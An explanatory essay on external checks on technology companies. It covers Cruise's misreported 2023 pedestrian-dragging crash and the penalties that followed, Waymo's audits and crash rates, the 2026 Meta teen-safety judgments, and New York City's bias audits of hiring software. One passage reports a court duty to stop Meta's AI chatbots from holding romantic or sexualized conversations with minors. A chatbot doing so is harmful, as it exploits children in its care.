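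At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, a woman was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco against the signal. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet with her underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

Exponent traced the second movement to the software that detects collisions. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which locates objects with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the software recorded a side collision instead of a frontal one. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side collision the car was programmed to pull over. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for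 a place to stop. The software never identified the woman under the car. The car stopped because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software treated as a fault.

Exponent concluded that a human driver probably could not have avoided hitting the woman either, but that an alert driver would not have driven on afterwards and dragged her.

### What Cruise knew and what it told each agency

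A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in Cruise's database by 2:23 a.m. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer, Matt Wood, told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved after the collision, probably with the woman under it. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second recording from nine cameras that showed the collision and the dragging. That morning 109 people attended at least one of two meetings where the dragging was discussed. Even so, Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

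Cruise planned to play the recording for regulators and wait for questions. Notes from a meeting to prepare for NHTSA describe the car's second movement as the "biggest issue candidly". But nobody raised it with the agency, and Wood's home internet connection kept interrupting the video.

| Agency | What happened on October 3 | When it got or clearly saw the full recording |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The video failed, and Cruise did not mention the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
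| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The two sides dispute which video Cruise played; Cruise did not mention the dragging | October 13 |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video played properly, and officials asked about the second movement | 3:30 p.m. that day |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Cruise telephoned but did not mention the dragging | October 19 |

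DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees remembered playing the full video, but one agreed with the DMV, and a search of Wood's computer did not settle the question. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers thought Cruise had probably played the full video but that officials might not have been able to see the end. They rightly added that the answer hardly mattered, because Cruise should have told the officials about the dragging.

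The DMV learned of it from another government agency and asked for the full recording. On October 13, Cruise showed a different edit that lacked the clearest camera angles. Cruise uploaded the 45-second version only after officials insisted. The public had found out a week earlier, when *Forbes* quoted a city politician.

The written reports were worse than the meetings. Cruise filed its one-day report with NHTSA at 2:37 p.m. on October 3, about an hour after sending the recording, and left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging, but one of the two people who had to approve it, a lawyer, had discussed the dragging that morning. In the ten-day report, which no lawyer reviewed, Cruise said there were no updates. It did not describe the car's second movement until November 3, after GM had urged it to.

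### What the company's own reviews could establish

Quinn Emanuel had far better access than most auditors. Its lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the government.

The best evidence that Cruise did not intend to hide the dragging is that it gave NHTSA the recording before filing the incomplete report. But some employees recalled a colleague's relief that the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and a bad internet connection cannot explain why the ten-day report was still wrong.

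Both reviews had important limits. The lawyers did not interview the regulators who said Cruise had misled them, or assess whether the cars were safe. Exponent relied on Cruise's data and did not review the company's overall safety systems or culture. But a review can be useful even when its subject pays for it. These two embarrassed Cruise, which needed to regain regulators' trust, and a judge at the utilities commission had ordered the company to submit the law firm's report.

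### California's penalties and the federal consent order

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), dated October 24, immediately stopped Cruise's commercial driverless service. The DMV's grounds were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date and could not be lifted until Cruise showed that it had corrected the faults.

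Cruise then paused all driverless operations and recalled the driving systems in 950 vehicles for a software update that would have kept the car still after the October crash. It offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle a separate case about what it had told the commission. The final settlement was $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

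NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million. It ran for two years, and the agency could add a third. Cruise had 60 days to submit a corrective action plan, a written plan for curing the fault, which in this case was its crash reporting. It also had to report every 90 days on:

- how many cars it ran and how far they drove in each ZIP code;
- important software updates;
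- known traffic violations;
- the measures it used to judge safety, and the results that would make it expand or shrink its service.

If Cruise broke the order, NHTSA could immediately ask a federal court to enforce it. But the order did not appoint a monitor, so the agency depended largely on Cruise's own figures. Cruise had also reviewed its past crash reports and found four others that needed more detail.

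### How deferred prosecution works

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but put the case on hold while the company meets agreed conditions. They drop the charge if the company complies and can take it to trial if it doesn't.

A consent decree usually settles a civil case, and a judge enforces it. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors normally decide whether the company has complied, and judges have little power to change the terms. Companies often sign consent decrees while denying wrongdoing, as the meatpackers did in 1920, but Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement required it to admit and accept responsibility for the charge against it, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

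The November 2024 agreement required Cruise to pay a $500,000 fine, run a safety compliance program, cooperate with government investigations and report annually to the prosecutors for three years. Cruise was charged with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. That charge is hard to reconcile with the finding by Cruise's own lawyers, Quinn Emanuel, that the company had not intended to mislead. Cruise admitted to the charge to avoid a trial, so the admission is weaker evidence than a verdict, but it is still a significant concession.

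GM had signed a similar agreement in 2015 over a defective ignition switch. It admitted failing to disclose the defect to NHTSA, and it had acknowledged 15 deaths, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Eight years later, Cruise, which GM controlled, still misreported a crash. GM pressed Cruise to correct the record, perhaps because of what it had learned from the earlier agreement.

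GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. NHTSA later closed its investigation of the cars because of the recall and because none of Cruise's driving systems were still on public roads. So for most of its two-year term, the consent order covered a robotaxi service that no longer existed. The fines and the state settlement came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. The suspension was a much heavier penalty because it stopped Cruise from earning money in its main market.

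### How a safety case is built

Crash reports describe what has already gone wrong, whereas a safety case is meant to show in advance that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test, then gives the evidence for each and explains why that evidence is sufficient. Developers of advanced AI models have also begun to write safety cases.

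Part of a safety case for a car like Cruise's might look like this:

1. **Main claim:** the car is safe enough to carry passengers in San Francisco without a driver.
2. **Narrower claim:** after a collision, the car does not cause further injury.
3. **Argument:** it makes an emergency stop if it hits a person head-on, and otherwise leaves the traffic lane.
4. **Evidence:** simulated and staged collisions in which it chose the right response.
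5. **Assumption:** the software can tell which part of the car was hit.

The October crash disproved the assumption. A good reviewer would have asked what happens if the software gets the location wrong, and whether the car checks for someone underneath before it moves. The reviewer could not answer those questions from thousands of successful tests if the person in every test stood in full view of the sensors.

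An auditor can check the process behind a safety case, including whether the company states its claims clearly, keeps records and has someone independent review the argument. Or she can test the substance by choosing her own scenarios, examining raw data and deciding whether the evidence supports the main claim. Testing the substance requires more access and expertise, and someone must first decide how safe the cars must be.

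### What TÜV SÜD examined at Waymo

Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, for three reviews. The first covered its program for working with police, firefighters and other emergency crews. Waymo (2024) announced that the program followed industry best practice. According to Waymo's statement in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024), the review included closed-course tests in which the car recognized officers' instructions and handled active accident scenes.

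The other two reviews took several months, and Waymo (2025) announced the results that November. For the safety case program, TÜV SÜD read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to check that they followed them. It found that the program followed all the guidance in a best-practice document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, and met ISO 15026-2. That international standard covers the structure and contents of assurance cases, a category that includes safety cases, but sets no limit on how often a driverless car may crash.

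The third review covered the staff who advise cars remotely. A car can send them a request for more information when it encounters something unusual, such as a confusing road closure. TÜV SÜD examined training and practice, and watched the staff work for several days. It found that the program followed another AVSC document.

These findings are useful because a company that tracks its claims and evidence carefully is more likely to notice when a new fault undermines one of them, and a site visit can reveal whether staff follow the written policy. But Waymo did not announce that TÜV SÜD had certified the cars as safe, judged the evidence sufficient or checked crash rates. The announcement also lists no weaknesses or corrective action, so readers cannot tell how demanding the audits were. Waymo chose and paid the auditor, and two of the three criteria in the 2025 audits came from the industry.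 Waymo has said it spent years helping to shape such best practices.

The audit of remote assistance also left open whether the law should treat remote staff as drivers. An auditor can confirm that they follow best practice without deciding that question. Waymo says its software controls the car at all times and does not rely solely on the remote worker's input. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that even one additional input can make a person a driver. On his view, the car may briefly become a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise.

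### Waymo's crash rates and recalls

Waymo's strongest argument is its safety record. In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo cited its public comparison of its cars' crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets, and said its cars were already making roads safer. By September 2025, it had counted 127 million driverless miles, with about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities.

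Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though the human figure is an estimate. People often fail to report minor crashes, so researchers adjust for the missing ones. Serious crashes are more likely to be reported, so they give a fairer comparison. Waymo calculates the rates itself, but it takes its own crashes from the public reports it must file with NHTSA, so outsiders can check the count. The most persuasive evidence for Waymo's safety therefore depends on mandatory reporting.

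The comparison is weaker for deaths, because they are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule that applied to Pieces's hallucination rate, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate was below the human one. That is roughly twice what Waymo had driven by September 2025.

A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 cars after low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. That October, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after a news report showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of their buses, some of them after Waymo had changed the software to fix the problem. Waymo announced in November that its safety case program had passed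 TÜV SÜD's audit, and in December it recalled more than 3,000 cars.

TÜV SÜD had checked how Waymo managed its safety claims, not whether the cars stopped for school buses, so the recall does not show that the audit was wrong. It does show that a passenger or parent can infer little from such an audit about a particular danger.

NHTSA opened another investigation in January 2026, after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the child had run out from behind a parked vehicle, and that its car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, whereas an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. This is a reasonable defense, but the 14 mph figure comes from Waymo's own model of a human driver. Waymo told the utilities commission that month that it was providing more than 450,000 paid driverless trips a week, enough for even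 rare faults to matter.

### Whether crash reporting is the better check

Mandatory crash reports have advantages over an audit that a company commissions. Every operator must file them, including one that would never hire an auditor, and the company cannot choose a flattering scope. They also describe what the cars did, which matters more to the public than whether the paperwork follows a standard. A written report also gives prosecutors definite evidence. Cruise's report to NHTSA plainly left out the dragging, while nobody could prove which video the company had played for the DMV.

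But the threat of penalties did not make that report accurate. The omission was discovered because Cruise had also handed over a recording and several agencies were investigating the same crash. NHTSA, working alone with only the written report, might have taken much longer to discover the dragging. A fine also deters much less when discovery is unlikely. If a company thinks it has a one in ten chance of being caught, a $1.5 million penalty has an expected cost of only $150,000.

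Crash reports also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't cause a crash. When NHTSA closed its Cruise investigation, it noted that the company had identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, only five of them collisions. Officials used cameras on Austin's school buses to find the illegal passes, which were also not crashes. A good audit could look for such patterns in a company's logs before anyone is hurt.

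Companies have some fair objections to relying on reports. Cruise's staff thought the press was unfairly blaming their car for a crash a human driver had caused, and they had contacted regulators within hours. Some believed the one-day report was meant only to notify NHTSA of the crash. The order's request for "post-crash details" weakens that reading, but short deadlines do make honest mistakes more likely. NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days in 2025. Waymo can add that it submitted to audits no law required, and that punishing every imperfect report could lead companies to write as little as possible.

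Judging from these two companies, crash reporting is the better check on how safe the cars have been, provided that regulators also get the recordings. Waymo's audits are better evidence of how carefully it manages its safety work. Regulators can't tell from either one whether a company's reports are complete. NHTSA could find out by appointing an auditor to compare a random sample of crash reports with the cars' recordings and search the logs for near misses that companies didn't have to report.

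## The 2026 judgments on Meta and teenagers

In August 2026 two courts ordered Meta to change how Facebook and Instagram treat teenagers. A New Mexico judge imposed his order on August 6, after two trials. On August 26 a federal judge in California entered a consent judgment that Meta had negotiated with 51 attorneys general. Both complaints alleged that Meta had designed its products to keep teenagers using them and had misled the public about the risks. The consent judgment gives an outside auditor access to Meta's raw data and staff. The New Mexico order does not include the independent monitor that the state requested.

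### What Meta agreed to change

A group of states sued Meta in 2023, and their trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. By then the two sides had been negotiating for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). They settled in the second week of the trial. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on the day they asked for it, two weeks before responses to the motion were due. Anyone who objected therefore had little chance to tell her. Meta denies the allegations.

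The judgment covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Florida, New Mexico and Texas are missing from the list in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), though Texas announced its own deal the same day. For users under 18, Meta must:

- limit use to two hours a day by default;
- block access from midnight to 6 a.m. by default;
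- hold back notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours;
- hide the number of likes and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery;
- offer a feed that does not use an algorithm to target them;
- respond within six hours to 90% of their reports of harmful content.

The two-hour daily limit covers Facebook and Instagram together. Parents can lift both this limit and the night block, so the effect of these restrictions will depend on how many parents do. The six-hour response target is easy to measure, but Meta could meet it with fast, wrong answers.

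The headline figure of $17.1 billion is a maximum, spread over ten years. It includes about $459 million for older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Meta owes roughly another $5 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under equivalent limits and any of them with annual profits above $10 billion takes on comparable payments. If these rivals adopt the limits, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and its night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

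Involving Meta's rivals makes sense because a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. But it also means that the states stand to collect more from Meta if they get its competitors to adopt similar protections, and that the stricter protections for teenagers depend on companies that did not sign the agreement.

### Limits on mistakes about age

None of these protections works if Meta thinks a 14-year-old is an adult. The judgment therefore limits what it calls the false positive rate, the share of actual users aged 13 to 17 whom Meta classes as 18 or older. Meta can buy a method of estimating age or build its own, and the limits differ:

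| Age of user | Purchased method, within a year | Meta's own method, year one | Meta's own method, year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16 to 17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

For every 100,000 users aged 13 to 15, a purchased method may treat up to 3,000 as adults, and Meta's own method may treat up to 7,000 as adults in the first year. In exchange for the stricter limit, the judgment presumes that Meta has complied if an outside body has certified the purchased method and Meta runs it as tested. Meta gets no such presumption for a method it built.

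These limits do not cover adults wrongly classed as teenagers. Suppose a program estimates age from a photograph and is often wrong by a few years. If Meta treats everyone with an estimated age of 18 or more as an adult, it will class many 16-year-olds as adults. If it requires an estimate of at least 25, it will make that mistake less often, but it will class many 20-year-olds as teenagers. On a platform with five adults for every teenager, wrongly classing 5% of the adults would put one adult under teenage restrictions for every four teenagers. Some of those adults would then have to prove their age with an identity document.

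The rate also excludes teenagers who deliberately fool the method, so a method that is easy to trick can still pass. New York's rules for its own social media law, due to take effect in January 2027, separately require platforms to detect 98% of circumvention attempts.

For children under 13, who may not use the platforms, the duties are looser. Meta must build and test a prototype that predicts which users are under 13, then set itself a "reasonably achievable" target for removing accounts in each of the next two years. Every year it certifies how many such accounts it has acted against, and the auditor checks the count. Without an estimate of how many children under 13 have accounts, a count of 500,000 removals could represent most of them or only a small share.

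Meta made the prototype conditional on a promise from the attorneys general not to sue over data that it keeps solely to detect and remove users under 13. To find these users, Meta may have to use children's data, which the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts. The attorneys general made the promise, but they cannot bind the Federal Trade Commission, the law's main enforcer.

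### The auditor's powers

Section III of the judgment creates the auditor's role. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta must agree on the appointment with a bipartisan State Committee of no more than six attorneys general's offices. Either side can therefore refuse a candidate. Meta pays the auditor, which keeps the arrangement below the highest grade of independence, but it cannot hire a friendly firm without the committee's agreement.

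The judgment did not name the auditor. It took effect on August 27, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, and the auditor's engagement was to begin two months later, around October 27.

A work plan sets out what the auditor will examine. The auditor is then entitled to access to raw and aggregated data, internal documents and messages, systems and staff that are reasonably relevant to judging Meta's compliance. This is much more than Guidehouse received when it checked Meta's housing ads. The main exception is legally privileged material. For example, if Meta's lawyers commission a study of how well the night block works, the company may be able to withhold it.

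The judgment also protects employees who talk to the auditor. This could matter as much as access to data, because an outsider rarely knows which files to ask for. Much of what the public knows about Meta's treatment of teenagers came from former staff such as Arturo Béjar, who once led the company's child safety work and testified against it in Oakland and New Mexico.

Meta may comment on a draft before the auditor issues a final report. The company can use its comments to correct errors, such as a misread database, but it can also press for softer wording. The auditor has some protection against such pressure because it can take concerns directly to the State Committee.

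The auditor will issue five final reports, and its engagement ends 120 days after the last one. Most of Meta's duties last ten years, but the auditing lasts only about five, so the states will have to find violations without the auditor's help for about half the term.

If the auditor classifies a fault as a material weakness, Meta must write a corrective action plan, and the auditor must approve it. The auditor's other recommendations are not binding, so Meta may decline them.

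The reports are confidential. The public gets summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that outside verification was important but that the public would probably never see the data.

Some secrecy is reasonable because the evidence includes teenagers' private information and details that would help people evade the age checks, but neither reason applies to an error rate. A summary that gave the error rate for each age group, the sample size and the number of material weaknesses would let parents and researchers judge the result without revealing anyone's private information.

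Meta has a further reason to want confidentiality. The settlement does not cover the thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts, whose lawyers could ask a court for Meta's compliance records. So the company has an incentive to fight over every damaging sentence in a draft, much as Idaho stopped testing its budget tool while participants were suing.

### An invented failure, from draft to repair

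In this example, set in autumn 2027, Meta uses its own method to estimate age. An accredited tester runs the annual test that the judgment requires, using 2,000 users known to be 13 to 15. The method classes 180 of them, or 9%, as adults, which is above the first-year limit of 7%. With a sample of this size, the margin of error is a little over one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain the excess. If the tester had found 18 mistakes among only 200 teenagers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%, so the test would not show whether Meta had exceeded the limit.

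1. **Draft report.** The auditor reports the 9% rate and sends Meta the draft.
2. **Meta's comments.** Meta replies that 50 of the 180 tricked the method, for instance by showing it an older brother's face. Without them, the rate is under 7% and Meta passes.
3. **Final report.** The auditor examines the raw records and finds evidence of trickery in only 20 cases. The rate is still about 8%, so the auditor reports a material weakness to the State Committee.
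4. **Corrective action plan.** Meta proposes to retrain the model. The auditor refuses to approve the plan until Meta adds a date and a new test on different teenagers.
5. **Repair.** Meta retrains the model, and the new test gives a rate of 6%.

That result meets the first-year limit, but the second-year limit is 5%. If the repair takes until the second year, Meta will have fixed the old failure but still won't comply. If it refuses to do more, the states can go back to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, who kept the power to enforce and modify the judgment.

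The second and third steps show why access to raw data matters. An auditor who had only Meta's totals could check the division but not the claim that 50 teenagers had cheated. Even full access may leave gaps, because Meta must promptly delete most of the information it collects to determine someone's age. Deletion protects users, but it often prevents an auditor from re-examining an old decision, so the auditor has to rely on tests designed in advance.

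### The promise the auditor does not check

Section II.E.4 forbids Meta from making misleading statements about safety. The judgment excludes this duty from the audit, and the states can enforce it only if a majority of the State Committee (four of its six offices) agrees.

This gap is serious because deception was one of the three main allegations in the case, and the auditor will be the only outsider able to compare what Meta tells parents with Meta's own data. If Meta advertised that its age checks catch 99% of teenagers while the auditor's records put the figure at 92%, no one would be required to check the advertisement. The attorneys general on the committee would have to notice the problem and then win a vote. The states could have had the auditor check Meta's statements and still required a majority vote, which protects Meta from constant objections by a single ambitious official.

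### New Mexico's verdict and ruling

New Mexico sued Meta separately and took its case to judgment. In March 2026 a jury found that the company had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times. The jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platforms but would have stayed away if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. They imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, for a total of $375 million.

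Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta had created a public nuisance. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the right to clean air. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he adopted an analogy from Meta's lawyers in which the platforms are a factory, the posts and advertisements are its product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are its pollution. Under this analogy, a court may order the owner to stop the pollution and clean it up, but may not close the factory or dictate what it makes.

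Some of his evidence came from Meta's files. A 2019 internal document reported that 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who seek out children to abuse, were teenagers. That figure would be easier to interpret alongside the one for ordinary adults, but no company should recommend any teenagers to such people.

The evidence on mental health is more open to dispute. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, used a 2023 student survey to estimate that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media, or one in ten of all children that age. These figures imply that about half of all children that age have such a concern, so the measure is broad. Ward adjusted for other causes that the survey recorded, but could not adjust for those it did not. His estimates also cover all social media, not only Meta's. Meta's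 experts testified that existing studies do not prove causation. The judge found their approach too restrictive and added that, even setting aside Ward's percentages, Meta's design would very probably increase anxiety and lost sleep.

The New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, $420 million of it for treatment. The state had asked for $3.7 billion, according to Salvatore's *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (2026). The judge cut the plan from 15 years to five because a longer one would pay for harms that do not yet exist. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* reports that he also refused to fund new hospitals and reduced the sum to reflect Meta's share of the market.

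Meta must also hide like counts on young users' posts, stop sending them notifications at night and during the school day, and limit their use to 90 hours a month, according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). That averages about three hours a day, compared with two under the consent judgment. Because the New Mexico limit is monthly, a teenager could spend eight hours a day on the platforms for 11 days without reaching it.

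### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

The state wanted Meta to change the algorithm that chooses what teenagers see. An expert witness, Arvind Narayanan, had explained that Meta sets the algorithm's goals and could give more weight to safety or to what users say they value. The judge accepted that Meta's pursuit of engagement was harmful but would not order the company to change the algorithm's goals.

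Two laws limited what Judge Biedscheid could order. Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post. The First Amendment to the U.S. Constitution protects speech, including choices about which speech to present. Biedscheid held that Section 230 did not block the lawsuit, because the state was complaining about Meta's design and not about any particular post. But the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* reports that he concluded an order to change the recommendations would probably violate both laws, because it would change which posts people see.

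In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), one of the decisions he relied on, a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own expression, so Section 230, which covers only other people's content, did not protect them. But if recommendations are a company's own speech, the company has a stronger First Amendment argument against a court order to change them, so the reasoning that helps a state win its case can make the remedy harder to get.

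The judge gave the same reasons for not restricting infinite scroll and automatic video playback. That decision is harder to justify because both features work the same way whatever the video contains, and he was willing to restrict notifications and like counts, which also carry information. His position on the ranking algorithm is stronger, since a court cannot supervise the ranking without taking some view of what people should see.

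He also refused to order stricter age checks. He called the technology unproven, thought the requirement would put Meta at an unfair disadvantage to its competitors, and held that the 1998 children's privacy law did not let him make Meta collect children's data. Raúl Torrez, the state's attorney general, called this a misapplication of federal law. Throughout the case the judge had been wary of acting as a regulator. He told the lawyers he was "not a legislative, executive and judicial branch rolled into one", News From The States reported.

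### Chatbots, and reports in place of a monitor

The ruling requires Meta to prevent minors in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its AI chatbots. The judge had heard expert testimony on how adults and adolescents could misuse the chatbots to create such interactions.

Investigators can test this duty from outside with accounts registered to invented teenagers. If they hold 3,000 varied conversations and none turns romantic, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand conversations of that kind would. They would have to agree on what "romantic" means, since a chatbot might help a 15-year-old write a love poem without flirting with her. A bigger problem is that Meta has to know which users are minors. A child who has claimed to be 25 may get the adult chatbot, and the judge declined to order the age checks that might have identified her as a minor.

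New Mexico had asked for an independent monitor to check compliance. A Meta compliance executive testified that a monitor would only slow the development of new safety features (Salvatore, 2026, *Meta Safety Monitor Would Create Roadblock, Judge Told*). An extra layer of approval can cause delays, but a monitor who inspects results after a launch need not.

The judge settled for written reports from Meta itself, twice a year, on its progress with each measure, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M*. Meta files the reports with the court, and they are public. But the judge had already found Meta's regular public reports on how it enforces its rules inadequate. An expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, testified that those reports measure Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. A compliance report can have the same flaw. Meta could accurately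 report that it had removed every sexualized chat its filters detected, and the court would learn nothing about the chats they missed.

### The appeal

Meta said in March that it would appeal against the verdict, and in August that it would appeal against the ruling. Torrez expected the process to take months or years and said he would press for immediate payment. The duties last five years, but an appeal pauses them if Meta posts a bond to guarantee payment. They apply only in New Mexico, and Meta had no deadline for introducing them, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

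An appeals court will have both the fund and the Section 230 ruling to consider. Judge Biedscheid acknowledged that he could find no earlier New Mexico case of a court creating such a fund, and he relied on decisions about lead paint in California and opioids in West Virginia. The New Mexico Department of Justice says his judgment is the first to reject Meta's Section 230 defense. That makes it useful to other plaintiffs and gives Meta a strong reason to try to overturn it.

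### What Meta's consent made possible

| | Consent judgment | New Mexico ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $17.1 billion | $567 million, after a $375 million verdict |
| Time limit | Two hours a day, unless a parent lifts it | 90 hours a month |
| Choice of content | Teenagers can opt for a feed that is not personalized | No change to the algorithm |
| Age checks | Required, with limits on errors | None ordered |
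| Who checks | An auditor whom Meta and the states choose together | Meta |
| What the public sees | Summaries | Meta's reports |
| Length | Ten years for most duties | Five years |

The negotiated judgment goes further than New Mexico's in most respects, and it took effect without an appeal. Meta agreed to an alternative feed and to age checks, the two areas in which Judge Biedscheid thought the law restricted what he could order. A defendant can accept duties that a court could not have imposed, as Texas did in *Frew*. *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026) singles out the auditor as something the states won by negotiating that New Mexico could not get from its judge. The main advantage of New Mexico's judgment is openness, although the account it will make public is Meta's own.

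New Mexico also has a finding that Meta broke the law, made by a jury and a judge who heard the evidence. The other states gave up the chance of one when they settled in Oakland before the trial reached a verdict, and Meta admitted nothing. They had sought roughly $200 billion in penalties, according to *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026), and settled for less than a tenth of that. Whether that was a good bargain depends on their chances of winning and of defending the award on appeal. New Mexico won both its trials and got about 15% of what it had asked for in the second.

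Supporters think the design changes justify the compromise. Mick Tobin of the Young People's Alliance, an advocacy group, expects that hiding likes and letting teenagers turn off the algorithmic feed will reduce compulsive use. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law objects that the settlement relies on parents to police their children instead of making Meta change the default feed. Her objection has merit because few people change default settings. For the same reason, the daily limit and the night block, which are on by default, will probably have more effect than the option to turn off the algorithmic feed. Both orders still allow infinite scroll.

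Meta presents the settlement as a new standard for the industry. In an open letter, it urged YouTube and TikTok to adopt the same measures, arguing that the protections would work fully only if they did. Calvert cites critics who call this "regulatory capture via litigation", meaning that Meta is using a case against itself to set rules for its competitors. The suspicion is fair, but Meta is also right that limits on its own products leave most of the problem untouched. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, more American teenagers used YouTube and TikTok every day than Instagram.

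The hardest objection to the settlement concerns its effect on people who were not parties to it. Calvert notes that some of the changes might violate the First Amendment if a statute required them. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, argues by contrast that Meta has admitted its design can be regulated. Her inference is too strong, because a company can agree to restrictions that no legislature could impose. But Meta can waive only its own right to object, not the rights of its users. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objects that the settlement subjects adults as well as minors to age estimation and restricts what teenagers can do unless their parents intervene.

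In 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that a breach at a supplier might have exposed about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the supplier had used to review appeals about age. The deletion rules in Meta's judgment reduce this privacy risk but don't eliminate it, since data can leak before deletion.

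## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires audits of certain hiring software without waiting for a lawsuit, whereas Meta accepted an auditor after dozens of states had sued it. The City Council passed Local Law 144 in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. Employers must have the software checked for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. The city was the first government to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

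Hiring software can be biased. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, describes a tool that marked applicants down if their résumés contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club" (Columbia News Service, *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

### Which software the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools". Under the law and the city's rule implementing it, software qualifies only if it produces a prediction or classification, such as a score or ranking, and a computer at least partly determined which inputs to use and how much weight to give them. The law doesn't cover a formula whose weights a person set by hand.

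Second, the software must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rule, it does so only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. For example, if the software's score gets 40% of the weight, the law applies when two other factors get 30% each, but not when an interview gets 45% and references get 15%.

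While the rule was still a draft, the research institute Data & Society objected to this narrow reading. Its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* pointed out that employers don't typically use such tools to make the final decision. The final rule does cover early screening, but only if the software dominates that stage.

The law also protects only people who have applied for a specific job. Software that searches a bank of résumés for people to invite to apply is exempt, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law therefore doesn't help a qualified woman whom the software never shows to a recruiter.

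### Auditors, publication and fines

An auditor does not count as independent if she helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor during the audit, or has a significant financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors, and an auditor can qualify even if she hopes the same client will hire her again next year.

Before using the tool, the employer must post on its website:

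- the date of the latest audit and the source of the data;
- the number of applicants, the selection rate and the impact ratio for each group;
- the number of people whose race or sex the auditor did not know;
- the date the employer began using the tool.

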